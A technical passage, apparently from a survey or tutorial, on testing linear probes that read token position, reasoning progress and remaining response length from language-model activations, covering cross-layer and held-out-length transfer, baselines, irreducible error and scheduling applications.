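This gives two matrices, with a row for each fitting layer and a column for each test layer. The diagonal holds the ordinary layer profile. Suppose a probe from layer 5 scores −2.0 at layer 20 but 0.85 after refitting, and layer 20's own probe scores 0.90. Then the layer 5 direction works almost as well at layer 20 as that layer's own, and only the units have changed. If the score after refitting were 0.10 instead, position would still be readable at layer 20, but along a different direction.

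With enough data, a refitted probe can't outperform the probe trained on the test layer, because that training could have found the same direction. A cell clearly higher than the diagonal entry in its column therefore suggests that the test layer's own probe overfitted. The matrices need not be symmetric. A probe from layer 20 may fail at layer 5 if the layers in between wrote the signal it uses, even when the layer-5 probe works well at layer 20.

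Each cell also needs a baseline. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) has this type of matrix for seven personas instead of layers. Each probe predicts how much one persona prefers various tasks, and each cell compares the probe's correlation with another persona's preferences to the correlation between the two personas' preferences. All the probes beat this baseline. For layers, a reasonable baseline is the refitted score of random directions, which can be well above zero when position affects many coordinates.

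### Why similar weights are weak evidence

A quicker method is to compute the cosine similarity between the weight vectors from two layers, but the result can be misleadingly low or high. Suppose two coordinates always have the same value. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) then give identical predictions, yet their cosine is 0. Now suppose instead that the coordinates vary independently and the second has 100 times the standard deviation of the first. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) have a cosine of 0.995, but their outputs have a correlation of only 0.1.

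Probe weights also vary between fits at the same layer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* fitted each of 150 probes five times at the same layer, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time. The median cosine between the two least similar fits was 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Any two fits shared three quarters of their training data, so fits on separate data would probably agree less. A cosine of 0.8 between probes at two layers may therefore be no lower than refitting at a single layer would give. Haufe and colleagues' activation patterns varied much less between fits, with a median cosine of 0.99, which is another reason to prefer them for comparing layers.

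For predicting transfer, the cosine should take into account how the activations vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) studied probes for truthfulness across different domains and used

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in how well probes worked in other domains, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations the ordinary cosine's share fell as low as 1%, while the weighted one explained at least 95%.

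The success is not very surprising, because cos_Σ is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. For least-squares probes of position, the old probe's R² after refitting exactly equals the new layer's own R² times the square of cos_Σ on the data used for fitting, with Σ taken from the new layer. For example, if the new layer's own probe has an R² of 0.90 and cos_Σ is 0.8, the old probe's R² is about 0.58. Computing cos_Σ requires the new layer's activations, and anyone who has those can just as well run the transfer test itself.

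## Testing the probe on sequence lengths it was not fitted on

A random split into training and test texts gives both sets the same range of lengths, so a probe can score well on the test set and still fail on longer texts. To detect this failure, the experimenter has to hold out lengths as well as texts.

### Choosing which lengths to hold out

Suppose an experimenter fits a probe on texts of up to 1,000 tokens, using a model trained on texts of up to 8,000 tokens. New texts can differ from the probe's training texts in three ways.

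- Texts of 2,000 to 4,000 tokens are new to the probe but ordinary for the model. If the probe fails on them, the fault most likely lies in the probe.
- Texts of 10,000 tokens are also longer than anything in the model's training. The position signal may itself break down, and then no probe could read it.
- Texts of up to 1,000 tokens, but with a larger share of short ones, contain no new lengths. What changes is how far along a text typically is at a given token.

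Which tokens to score depends on the target. For the position index, only the tokens after the first 1,000 in a long text test the probe on a new length, because the causal mask makes the residual streams of the earlier tokens independent of what follows. For the remaining count and the progress fraction, the early tokens also test it, because their labels depend on the full length.

The held-out texts should also differ in length from one another. Suppose a probe for progress outputs t/1,000 at token t. On texts of 2,000 tokens, its output is always twice the true value, which gives an R² of −3, but halving the output raises R² to 1. The probe then seems to measure progress on the wrong scale, although it only counts tokens. If the held-out set has equally many texts of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, the best single scale and offset give an R² of only 0.76.

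Changing the mix of text lengths can lower accuracy even when every length was in the fitting data. In the earlier collection with equally many texts of 100 and 1,000 tokens, a table of average progress at each token count had an R² of 0.85. On a collection with nine short texts for every long one, the same table has an R² of 0.57, while a table fitted on the new mix reaches 0.84. A probe that relies on typical lengths will lose accuracy in the same way. Running the old table on the new mix shows how large a drop to expect from this cause alone.

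Long texts often differ from short ones in content too, so it helps to vary one property at a time. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) does this with sequences of nested brackets. The researchers fitted linear probes for the currently open brackets on sequences of 10 to 40 tokens and tested them on sequences of 2,560 tokens with the same maximum nesting depth. A separate test kept the lengths at 10 to 40 tokens and doubled the maximum depth from 5 to 10. Length and content are rarely this easy to separate in natural text. For example, when Merzouk and colleagues fit a remaining-count probe on one dataset and test it on another with texts of a different length, the content changes as well.

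Good scores at several positions don't show that a probe transfers between them if a separate probe was fitted at each one. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) fits separate linear probes at positions 32, 64 and 100 to estimate how often a symbol has occurred so far. The paper states that these fits do not show that one readout works at all positions. One could test that by fitting a probe at position 32 and applying the same weights at 64 and 100.

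The true length of a response that hits the generation limit is unknown. Merzouk and colleagues discard these responses, because treating the cutoff as the end would teach the probe to underestimate how many tokens remain. This removes the longest responses, so the probe can only be tested on lengths below the limit.

### The cosine example past its fitted range

In the earlier example, the model encoded position as cos(πu), with u running from 0 to 1 over the fitted length. The best probe was û = 0.5 − 0.405 cos(πu), with an R² of 0.985. If the texts become twice as long and the model continues the same cosine, the probe predicts 0.905 at u = 1, 0.5 at u = 1.5 and 0.095 at u = 2, so its output falls while the true position rises.

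To score it on the second stretch, write v = u − 1. The error at each token is

u − û = v + 0.5 − 0.405 cos(πv)

and its mean square for v between 0 and 1 is about 1.33. The variance of u on this stretch is 1/12, so

R² = 1 − 1.33 / (1/12) ≈ −15

The correlation is −0.99. If the fitted length was 1,000 tokens, the mean absolute error rises from 29 tokens on the first stretch to 1,000 on the second.

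The size of a negative R² is a poor measure of how large the errors are. If the experimenter tests only tokens 1,001 to 1,100, the MAE is 151 tokens but R² is about −28, because the true positions vary so little within this short range. A test on held-out lengths should therefore report both MAE and R².

No single scale and offset corrects the probe's output on both stretches. The probe outputs 0.5 at both u = 0.5 and u = 1.5, and its output has zero correlation with position over the whole range from 0 to 2. On the second stretch alone, where the correlation is near −0.99, replacing û with 2 − û gives an R² of 0.985, but that formula is wrong for the first stretch.

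The table compares this failure with three others. In the first three rows, the probe is perfect up to u = 1. The last two columns give the R² after refitting only the scale and offset of the output, once on the new stretch alone and once on both stretches together.

| Output after u = 1 | R² | Correlation | Refitted, new stretch | Refitted, both stretches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises at half speed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
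| Stays at 1 | −3 | undefined | 0 | 0.80 |
| Restarts from 0 | −11 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Turns back (cosine) | −15 | −0.99 | 0.985 | 0 |

R² alone can show that the predictions are wrong, but not why. The correlation distinguishes an output that still orders the new tokens from one that has gone flat or reversed. Refitting on the new stretch measures how much information about position the direction still carries there, and refitting on both stretches tests whether one set of constants works for short and long texts. Both refits are needed because the flat output has an R² of 0.80 when refitted over the full range, even though it can't distinguish any two tokens after u = 1.

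If even the joint refit fails, the experimenter can refit all the weights on texts that cover the full range. Suppose the model also encodes sin(πu). The positions from u = 0 to u = 2 then form the full circle of the earlier example, and a new probe reaches an R² of 0.61 by using the sine, which had zero weight in the old probe.

Flattening can happen in trained networks. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) compares small recurrent networks trained with and without a marker that ends each sequence. In the networks trained with the marker, the hidden states spread along elongated clusters by position in the sequence. On sequences longer than those in training, the states collected at the ends of these clusters or moved outside the region they had occupied in training. The paper suggests that the networks track length because they have to predict the marker, and that this tracking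 makes them perform worse on longer sequences.

### Progress probes on long reasoning traces

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues (2025, revised May 2026) held out long traces in this way. They took 25,175 mathematics questions, set aside 2,518 for evaluation, and had three reasoning models, DeepScaleR-1.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, write one trace per question. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The ten-class progress probes read a layer about 29%, 57% or 86% of the way through the model. They trained the probes only on traces of at most 16K tokens. On the evaluation questions, DeepScaleR wrote 133 longer traces, Qwen3-0.6B wrote 42 and Qwen3-4B wrote 640.

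At the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the probe's accuracy fell from 35.9% on short traces to 21.2% on long ones. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, it fell from 30.7% to 13.1%. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

A predictor that only counts tokens could do about as well on the long traces. If it treated every trace as 16,000 tokens long and predicted "last tenth" for every token past that point, it would be right for 30% of the tokens in a 20,000-token trace and 15% of those in a 32,000-token trace. Scoring above chance is therefore weak evidence that either probe still tracks the reasoning.

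The paper's first version, *Predicting thinking time in Reasoning models* (2025), also gives the average distance between the predicted and the correct class for DeepScaleR. At the middle layer, this distance grew from 0.82 classes on short traces to 2.87 on long ones. On long traces, the probe therefore did better than random guessing, which would be off by 3.3 classes on average, but worse than always choosing a middle class, which would be off by 2.5. Its probabilities were also more concentrated on a few classes for long traces, so it was more confident where it was more often wrong.

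In the same version, the researchers tried a small transformer that read a window of consecutive hidden states. It learned to map token position to progress until they started the windows at random places in the trace. This removed position within the window as a cue, but each residual stream may still have encoded the token count. Accuracy on long traces stayed between 15% and 18%.

The revised paper compares probes with token-position baselines on another set of traces, from three mathematics benchmarks. The baseline below estimates progress from the current token count and the benchmark's average trace length. The figures are mean absolute errors, in percentage points, on traces longer than 16K tokens. The probe reads only the current token's residual stream at a middle layer.

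| Model | Long traces | Probe | Average-length baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 36 | 33.5 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30 | 15.2 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40 | 13.7 | 36.7 |

DeepScaleR's probe does slightly worse than the baseline, and both do worse than a constant guess of 50%, which would be off by about 25 points if the scored tokens are spread evenly. By contrast, the Qwen3-4B probe's error of 13.7 points is hard to explain by token counting, so this probe may have picked up something about the individual trace that still holds when the length changes. But there are only 40 long traces, and the Qwen3-0.6B probe had a lower error on long traces than on short ones (15.2 points against 21.1), which suggests that the two sets differ in more than length.

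On long traces, fine-tuning the models to print their own progress estimates gave a lower error than the probe for DeepScaleR but not for Qwen3-4B. The better of the two fine-tuned versions had an error of 26.0 points for DeepScaleR and 19.4 for Qwen3-4B.

#### When one prefix has several true answers

Part of the error would remain even with a perfect probe. If a model has written k tokens and a sampled continuation τ adds |τ| more, the progress at that point turns out to be

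g = k / (k + |τ|)

After the same 1,000 tokens, a trace may run for 1,000 more or 3,000 more, so its progress at that point could be 50% or 25%. A label computed from the observed trace is therefore one of several possible correct values.

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues measured how much these answers vary. They cut 500 traces per model at six places each and sampled eight continuations from every cut, for a total of 24,000 continuations per model. For each prefix, they computed the average distance of the eight values of g from their mean. This distance was 6.5 percentage points for Qwen3-0.6B, 5.9 for DeepScaleR and 2.7 for Qwen3-4B.

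These distances are roughly the error that a perfect predictor would make. They are somewhat too low because the mean comes from the same eight values (about 6% too low if the values are normally distributed). On short benchmark traces, the best DeepScaleR probe had an error of 15.7 points, so ambiguity could account for a little over a third of that error. Ambiguity also limits class accuracy, because each class is only ten points wide and a shift of six points often moves a label into the next class.

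### Telling probe failure from model failure

When a probe fails on long texts, plotting the model's perplexity against token position can help identify the cause. If perplexity stays level and a new probe fitted on long texts does well, the activations still contain the position information, and the original probe's weights caused the failure. If perplexity rises sharply, the activations have probably changed.

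#### When the model's position vectors change

*Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* examines what happens to the position mean vectors beyond the model's training length. The researchers trained six versions of TinyLlama on texts of 2,048 tokens and ran them on texts of 8,192. In four versions, including the one with ALiBi, the vectors changed rapidly after token 2,048 and soon resembled none of the earlier ones, while perplexity rose. On a collection of books, the perplexity of the full-attention RoPE version rose from 10.2 at 2K tokens to over 1,000 at 4K.

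Two versions kept a stable perplexity on long texts, and their later position vectors stayed similar to earlier ones. One used RoPE with attention windows of 512 tokens, and the other used no positional encoding and windows of 80 tokens. This stability does not help a position probe, because tokens far into the text share practically the same position vector, as in the windowed version described earlier. With 80-token windows, this applies at layer 10 to everything after about token 800, so a probe for t on that layer cannot distinguish those positions.

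An experiment on the version without a positional encoding also provides some causal evidence. The researchers stretched the familiar position vectors over twice as many positions and inserted them at layer 4. Perplexity dropped from over 1,000 to 15.6 at 4K tokens, but rose from 11.9 to 13.5 at 2K. The unfamiliar vectors therefore seem to cause much of the breakdown, at least in this 1.1-billion-parameter model.

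Methods that extend a model's usable length can make a probe's scale wrong even while the model keeps working. With Dynamic NTK, which changes the speed of RoPE's rotations, the RoPE version had a perplexity of only 10.5 at 4K tokens. Doubling the length stretched the original position vectors along the sequence by a factor of 2.05, so the vector at token 3,000 resembled the one previously at about token 1,460. A probe fitted on the unmodified model would probably output about 1,460 for token 3,000, and rescaling its output should correct most of the error.

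Learned position vectors have a simpler failure at positions that no training text reaches. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) proves that training never adjusts the vectors for these positions to the task. Each vector keeps its random starting value or, with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, goes to zero. A probe at the input then outputs noise or a constant at these positions, and fitting it on longer texts doesn't help because the vectors never learned an order.

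#### Gradual changes within the training length

Activations can also drift on texts shorter than the model's training length. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, fed Llama-3.2-1B texts of different lengths and measured how much one coordinate of the first layer's attention output varied from text to text. With random tokens and no positional encoding, the standard deviation fell roughly as 1/√N for texts of N tokens. It also fell for ordinary sentences with positional encoding.

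Less variation between texts means less noise from content, so it isn't a problem in itself. A shift in the average is more serious because it moves the probe's output directly. Li and colleagues found such a shift in one-layer models that they trained on up to 16 tokens and tested on up to 16,384. The models had to find the largest item in a list, and their accuracy fell from 99.6% to 20.8%. Normalising the attention output reduced the shift but raised the final accuracy only to 22.6%. These small models have no residual connections, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the residual stream of a full model.

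#### Heads that use position and heads that use content

A model may also handle long inputs well by relying on content instead of position. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) uses two tasks to separate these strategies. In the number task, the last token gives the number of places to go back, and the token there is either the answer or another number to follow. In the letter task, each item is a pair whose second letter matches the first letter of the pair to visit next. The number task needs heads that attend to a place in the sequence, while the letter task can be solved by heads that attend to a matching symbol.

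A 12-layer RoPE model was trained on each task, then tested on inputs lengthened with symbols it did not need to find the answer. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to 850 tokens, 53 times the original length. The number model hardly generalised to longer inputs.

One possible explanation is geometric. To pick out one of n places with a single RoPE frequency, a head has to distinguish n angles on a circle, and at least two of them must lie within 2π/n radians of each other. In the researchers' construction, the gap between the best and second-best attention scores is then at most about 2π²/n², which is 0.077 at 16 tokens and 0.002 at 100. When the head picks out a symbol instead, the number of angles depends on the size of the alphabet, not the length of the sequence. With eight letters and a slow rotation of 0.0027 radians per token, the bound falls only from 0.26 at 16 tokens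 to 0.13 at 100. Trained models can combine several frequencies, so these bounds don't apply to them directly.

Urrutia and colleagues also gave one-step versions of the tasks to GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning switched off. At length 100, all three were right less than 10% of the time on the number task and more than 65% on the letter task. Such inputs are very short for these models, so a model can fail to use exact positions even when the text is within its training length.

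A test of whether a model still handles position on long texts should therefore use a behaviour that requires position. A model could answer questions about content well by matching symbols alone. Even the number task is an imperfect check on a probe for t, because it requires counting back from the current token. A model can fail at that and still carry a readable count from the start of the text.

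## Reading how many tokens of a response remain

A probe can only predict how many tokens remain, unlike the position index, because the count depends on tokens the model has not yet sampled. Judging the probe's error requires knowing how much response length varies when the same model answers the same prompt repeatedly.

### The error that no probe can remove

Suppose a model's answers to a prompt are 100 tokens long half the time and 300 tokens long the other half. At the end of the prompt, any estimate between 100 and 300 is off by 100 tokens on average, and no probe can do better. In general, estimating the median of the possible lengths gives the lowest MAE, which equals the average distance of those lengths from the median. If the lengths follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this minimum is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ.

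In *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured σ by having Qwen3-32B answer each of 300 prompts from chatbot conversations 200 times. The minimum error averaged 129.5 tokens. The best predictor they trained on the prompt's activations, a nonlinear network, had an error of 168.1 tokens, so even a perfect predictor would have about three quarters of that error.

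The minimum error grows with the length of the answers. Across six models, σ was roughly 11% to 20% of the mean length, plus a constant that differed by model, so an error of 50 tokens may be excellent on one dataset and poor on another. The normal distribution is also only an approximation. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) treats the lengths for a single prompt as heavy-tailed, meaning very long responses are more common than under a normal distribution.

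Forecasting the remaining length is possible because the chance of stopping changes during a response. If it were the same after every token, the expected remaining count would be the same at token 500 as at token 1, and the response so far would not help a probe predict it. Predicting the mean length would then be off by about 74% of that mean on average. In Shi and colleagues' data, σ was typically only about 15% of the mean. For one prompt with a mean length of 1,946 tokens, the chance of stopping stayed near zero for most of the response and then rose to nearly one over about 350 tokens.

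A model could decide when to stop by checking after each token whether its answer is complete, without any earlier estimate of when that will happen. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) argues that a model that can determine when to stop must also carry signals about the eventual length, but this doesn't follow. Whether a model carries such signals has to be tested empirically.

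### One linear layer on seven datasets

Merzouk and colleagues fitted linear probes to three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B. Two of their datasets are counting tasks, in which the prompt asks the model to count up to, or down from, a number between 0 and 300. The other five consist of natural language:

- GSM8K, school mathematics
- MATH, competition mathematics
- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions with reasoning
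- OpenThoughts-1k, problems that need long reasoning
- TriviaQA, short factual questions

They tested every combination of model and dataset except Mistral on TriviaQA, 20 in all, and compared three predictors of the number of remaining tokens on each.

- The constant median gives the same number at every token, namely the median remaining count in the test set.
- The countdown starts from a probe that estimates the total length at the last token of the prompt. The prediction then falls by one with each token until it reaches zero.
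- The per-token probe reads the current token's residual stream and does not receive the token count t.

As noted earlier, each probe reads the concatenated streams of all layers. For Llama, this means 33 vectors of 4,096 numbers, or about 135,000 weights. (For their steering experiment, the researchers used only the weights belonging to one layer.)

For Llama on GSM8K, the mean absolute error per token was 70.2 for the constant median, 44.0 for the countdown and 36.6 for the per-token probe.

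A probe can easily beat the constant median because most of the variation in the remaining count is between early and late tokens of the same response, and the probe can capture much of that variation by reading the token count. In one of the shuffled-label controls described earlier, the counts are shuffled within each response, so the probe learns each response's average remaining count but nothing about the position within it. Its error was still 67.6 tokens.

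The countdown is a harder baseline than the constant median because it uses the exact number of tokens generated so far and a length estimate for the prompt. Its error is 26 tokens lower than the constant median's, while the per-token probe's is 34 tokens lower. If the probe beats the countdown, the residual streams during the response must contain information that the countdown lacks. The table gives both errors in tokens.

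| Dataset | Llama, countdown | Llama, probe | Olmo, countdown | Olmo, probe | Mistral, countdown | Mistral, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 29.8 | 34.4 | 31.6 | 33.4 | 137.8 | 69.5 |
| Counting down | 4.8 | 4.4 | 8.6 | 4.5 | 37.4 | 20.8 |
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 36.6 | 94.5 | 76.7 | 82.9 | 66.9 |
| MATH | 123.3 | 109.9 | 131.9 | 123.1 | 132.2 | 122.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 123.3 | 123.6 | 127.2 | 133.5 | 141.1 | 138.6 |
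| OpenThoughts-1k | 129.1 | 131.5 | 191.8 | 196.0 | 158.2 | 133.6 |
| TriviaQA | 60.9 | 50.1 | 140.9 | 116.8 | not run | not run |

The per-token probe beats the constant median in all 20 combinations. It beats the countdown by more than one token in 13, is within one token of it in two, and does worse in five. The later streams may still add information where the probe does worse, because the probe has to extract the token count from the stream, while the countdown is given it. A fairer comparison would give the probe the token count and the prompt-end estimate as extra inputs.

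Some of the probe's lead over the countdown may also come from registering that the response has not ended yet, which the countdown ignores. In the example with answers of 100 or 300 tokens, a countdown from 200 has an average error of about 87 tokens. But any response still running after token 100 must be the long one. A predictor that counts tokens and discards lengths that are no longer possible has an average error of 50, without using the response's content. The gain should be smaller in real data, where lengths usually cluster around one value, but Merzouk and colleagues do not report such a baseline.

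For the counting tasks, the training and test sets each contain one response for every number from 0 to 300, so the results don't show whether the probe works on new prompts. Counting down is also especially easy, since the number the model has just written determines how many are left.

On GSM8K, the error for a larger model, Qwen3-32B, was 32.8 tokens, compared with 85.8 for always predicting the median. This result comes from a single training run, while the other figures are averages of three runs.

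### How much the prompt already gives away

To see how close the prompt-end estimate comes to the best possible one, Merzouk and colleagues had Llama answer each of the 1,319 GSM8K test prompts ten more times. Response lengths differed from the median of all ten by an average of 30.0 tokens, which underestimates the smallest possible average error because that median includes the response being compared. They differed from the median of the other nine by an average of 34.8 tokens, which overestimates it because a median of nine values is noisy.

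At the end of the prompt, the probe's error was 42.3 tokens, or 1.22 to 1.41 times this minimum, compared with 58.7 tokens for always predicting the median. These errors weight every response equally, unlike the per-token errors, which give long responses more weight. The best nonlinear network of Shi and colleagues had a ratio of 1.30, so the linear probe seems to do about as well relative to the minimum, although the models and prompts differ.

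The minimum depends on how the software samples tokens. It would be zero with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The minimum also applies only to predictions made at the end of the prompt. Shi and colleagues point out that each new token carries information about the remaining length, so a predictor that runs during the response can be more accurate. The uncertainty shrinks on average, but a token that opens a new line of reasoning can increase it, so their statement that it can only shrink is incorrect.

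Part of the prompt-end estimate can be made without activations. Merzouk and colleagues fitted a ridge regression on the prompt's length and weighted word counts. It had an error of 50.5 tokens and achieved half of the probe's improvement over always predicting the median. Prompt length alone gave an error of 52.4 tokens and word counts alone gave 52.0, so the two cues largely overlap.

This result weakens an inference in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), which probes the prompt's activations for the length and other properties of the coming response. The paper takes non-trivial predictions as evidence that the model plans its response. But a regression on the words of a question also makes non-trivial predictions, even though it cannot plan. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" for their own results.

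#### Responses that did not finish

All these errors apply only to responses that ended within 1,024 tokens. For Llama, dropping the unfinished ones removed at most 0.5% of responses on GSM8K and the counting tasks. It removed 5% of the training responses and 14% of the test responses on MMLU-Pro, about 15% of both on MATH, and 37.5% and 31% on OpenThoughts-1k.

When the probe is in use, nobody knows in advance which responses will finish within the limit. About a third of Llama's OpenThoughts responses would not, and the probe was never fitted on such responses, so it would probably underestimate how many tokens remain. The reported error of 131.5 tokens does not cover these cases. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) addresses the question left out here by probing a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model for whether an ongoing trace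 will converge.

### Moving the probe to another dataset

Merzouk and colleagues also tested per-token probes on datasets the probes were not fitted on. They counted a transfer as successful if the probe beat a baseline that always predicts the new dataset's median. This standard is demanding in one respect, because the probe has no information about typical lengths in that dataset.

| Fitted on | Tested on | Successful transfers |
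|---|---|---|
| Natural language | Other natural-language datasets | 19 of 26 |
| Natural language | Counting tasks | 10 of 18 |
| Counting tasks | Natural language | 0 of 22 |
| Counting tasks | The other counting task | 2 of 6 |

Probes fitted on natural language succeeded in 29 of 44 cases, while probes fitted on counting succeeded in 2 of 28. The researchers suggest that a probe can solve a counting task with any direction that tracks the number in the prompt, and that this direction may not relate to response length in other tasks. The small size of the counting datasets is probably not the main reason their probes did worse, because the OpenThoughts probe for Llama had only about 500 finished training responses and still succeeded on three of its four new datasets.

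A probe fitted on one task can work well on a similar task. On OpenThoughts, the Llama probe fitted on MMLU-Pro had an error of 147 tokens, compared with 137 for the probe fitted on OpenThoughts itself. On MMLU-Pro, the OpenThoughts probe had an error of 133 tokens, compared with 122 for the MMLU-Pro probe.

GSM8K was the hardest target, with 2 successes in 6 attempts. Llama's OpenThoughts probe had a mean absolute error of 108 tokens on GSM8K, compared with 70 for always predicting the median and 39 for the probe trained on GSM8K. The OpenThoughts probe may still have been scaled to that dataset's longer responses. The researchers report only the mean absolute error, not the correlations or refits that would show whether the probe had the wrong scale or no longer tracked the number of tokens remaining.

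No response in these tests exceeds 1,024 tokens, so they cannot show whether a remaining-count probe works on responses longer than any it was fitted on. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues tested longer traces, and most of their progress probes lost accuracy on them.

### The jump at "Wait"

The per-token probe's estimate can rise during a response, whereas the countdown can only fall. Merzouk and colleagues looked for such rises where a model takes back what it has just written, using the token "Wait" to identify these places. Llama never wrote this token in its GSM8K test responses, so they used Qwen3-4B, which wrote it 55 times in 45 of 1,287 responses.

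At "Wait", the estimate of remaining tokens rose by an average of 72.8 from the token before. For comparison, the same change was measured at 100 other tokens, taken from responses with similar overall errors at similar positions, where the estimate fell by an average of 0.7. The estimate rose in 95% of cases at "Wait" and in 48% at the comparison tokens. Among 7,938 different tokens, "Wait" had the largest average rise.

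The researchers caution that the probe may simply give weight to the token "Wait", which tends to appear in the training responses when many tokens remain. The probe could easily do this because its concatenated input includes the embedding layer, where a token's identity is directly available. They note that the rise lasts for several tokens, which a weight on the embedding of "Wait" alone would not produce. However, attention can carry the identity of "Wait" to later tokens, so the longer rise does not rule out that explanation.

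The estimates around these tokens are also poor. All 55 occurrences are in the half of responses with the largest errors, and 53 are in the worst quarter. In the researchers' example, the estimate jumps from 71 to 277 tokens when 802 remain.

A stronger test would sample many continuations from just before and just after each "Wait" and compare their average lengths. If the probe tracks expected remaining length, its prediction should jump a lot where the average continuation becomes much longer, and only a little elsewhere. If the probe just adds a fixed amount for the token "Wait", the jump would be similar everywhere.

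### Predictors built for scheduling

Most earlier work on response length aimed to make servers faster. Suppose a server handles one request at a time and receives two together, one needing 500 tokens and the other 50. If the long one goes first, they finish after 500 and 550 steps, an average of 525, but running the short one first lowers the average to 300. The server can choose this order only if it can estimate the lengths.

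*Response Length Perception and Sequence Scheduling* (2023) prompted the model to predict the length of its response, and improved these predictions with further training. Grouping requests of similar predicted length raised throughput by 86%. *OUTLETS* (2026) notes that this method requires a modified prompt and delays the response, because the model must write its prediction first. Other systems used a separate small language model to estimate the length from the prompt.

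In *Don't Stop Me Now*, Shahout, Malach and colleagues (2024) instead read the remaining count from the activations of Llama-3-8B after every token. Their predictor has a hidden layer of 512 ReLU units, although they call it a linear classifier. It sorts the remaining count into ten bins of about 51 tokens each. Activations from layers 10 to 15 worked best.

Single predictions fluctuate a lot, so the method smooths them. At each step, it moves about 1/51 of the previous probability in each of the ten bins to the next lower bin, because one fewer token remains. It then multiplies the result by the new prediction and rescales it to sum to one. The final estimate draws on all tokens so far, so its accuracy does not measure what a single residual stream contains.

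The smoothed estimate had an error 2.66 times lower than a countdown from a separate model that read only the prompt. The two methods differ in both their source of information and whether they update during the response, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of those differences. The countdown used by Merzouk and colleagues starts from the same model's activations, so a comparison with it comes closer to isolating the effect of updating.

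Piotrowski, Bystroński and colleagues (2025), in *When Will the Tokens End?*, combined layers 8 to 15 with a graph network, which treats the layers as connected nodes. On 1,000 prompts, the larger version had errors of 9.5 tokens for Gemma-7B, 13.6 for Mistral-7B and 25.4 for Llama-3-8B. These errors are much smaller than the linear probe's, but the responses were short, mostly under 150 tokens for Llama. On a 60-token response, always guessing that 30 tokens remain would be off by only 15 on average. The paper gives no constant or countdown baseline, so it is hard to judge how good its results are.

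Its relative errors also look wrong. For Gemma, the paper reports average errors of 9.5 tokens and 0.5% of the true remaining count. Both can be true only if the remaining counts reach about 2,000 tokens.

#### A later test of linear readouts

*LEAP* provides the closest later evidence. In it, Yan, Zhong and Li (2026) built a scheduler around a linear readout from one late layer at the last token of the prompt. They tested the readout with Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three datasets of instructions and conversations. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the readout had a lower error than every nonlinear predictor they compared it with. On ShareGPT conversations with Llama, its error was 145.7 tokens, compared with 160.2 for the network of Shahout and colleagues and 196.0 for a separate model that reads the prompt's text.

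The readout's training labels drew on several responses per prompt, which gave it an advantage over some competitors. This probably mattered little, because with labels from single responses, its error for Qwen3-8B on ShareGPT rose only from 171.6 to 173.3, while the best competitor's error was 278.8.

Yan and colleagues fitted the square root of the response length and then squared the output, which keeps very long responses from dominating the fit. When they fitted the length itself, the average error for Qwen3-8B on two datasets rose from 149.6 to 162.7 tokens. Reading all layers at once lowered the error only from 149.5 to 144.6 tokens, so most of the signal at the end of the prompt in that model is available from a single layer.

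They also compared a countdown with estimates refreshed during the response. Refreshing lowered the error from 154.6 to 142.0 tokens on ShareGPT and from 111.9 to 103.8 on another set of conversations. This agrees with the finding that the residual streams during a response add information, but the two readouts were trained on different labels, which may account for some of the improvement.

Transfer was uneven here too. A readout fitted on mostly ordinary chatbot conversations ranked requests usefully on other instructions and on mathematics, but on non-English prompts its rank correlation with the true lengths was only 0.50. A wrong scale cannot explain this failure, because shifting or stretching the estimates does not change a rank correlation. Updating the readout's weights with the lengths of completed responses raised the correlation to 0.82, so the activations still contained much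 of the information, but along a different direction.

A lower error does not always help a scheduler. In tests by Yan and colleagues, refreshing the estimates during the response raised the average response time by 8% to 9%, because reading the activations after every token added work.

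## Ruling out other explanations for a good score

A probe could score well on new texts for several reasons. It could rely on wording that reveals how far into a text a passage comes, or on activations that drift slowly as a text goes on. If most texts have similar lengths, it could also use a token count to estimate progress. An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by changing the input or the baseline, because each predicts a different result.

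### Position cues in the wording

Many texts open and close in recognisable ways. Emails begin with a greeting, for example, and worked solutions often end with a phrase like "Therefore, the answer is". Numbered steps are an even stronger clue to position in the text.

A probe can get a respectable R² by recognising only the two ends of a text. Suppose it can tell only whether a token lies in the first tenth of the text, the last tenth or somewhere in between, and predicts a progress of 5%, 95% or 50% accordingly. Its R² is 0.49 over the whole text but 0 over the middle 80%, where it cannot order any two tokens.

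The experimenter can measure how well the wording alone predicts the probe's target by fitting a second predictor that receives the last 20 tokens of text and no activations. If this predictor does as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence of anything beyond recognising words.

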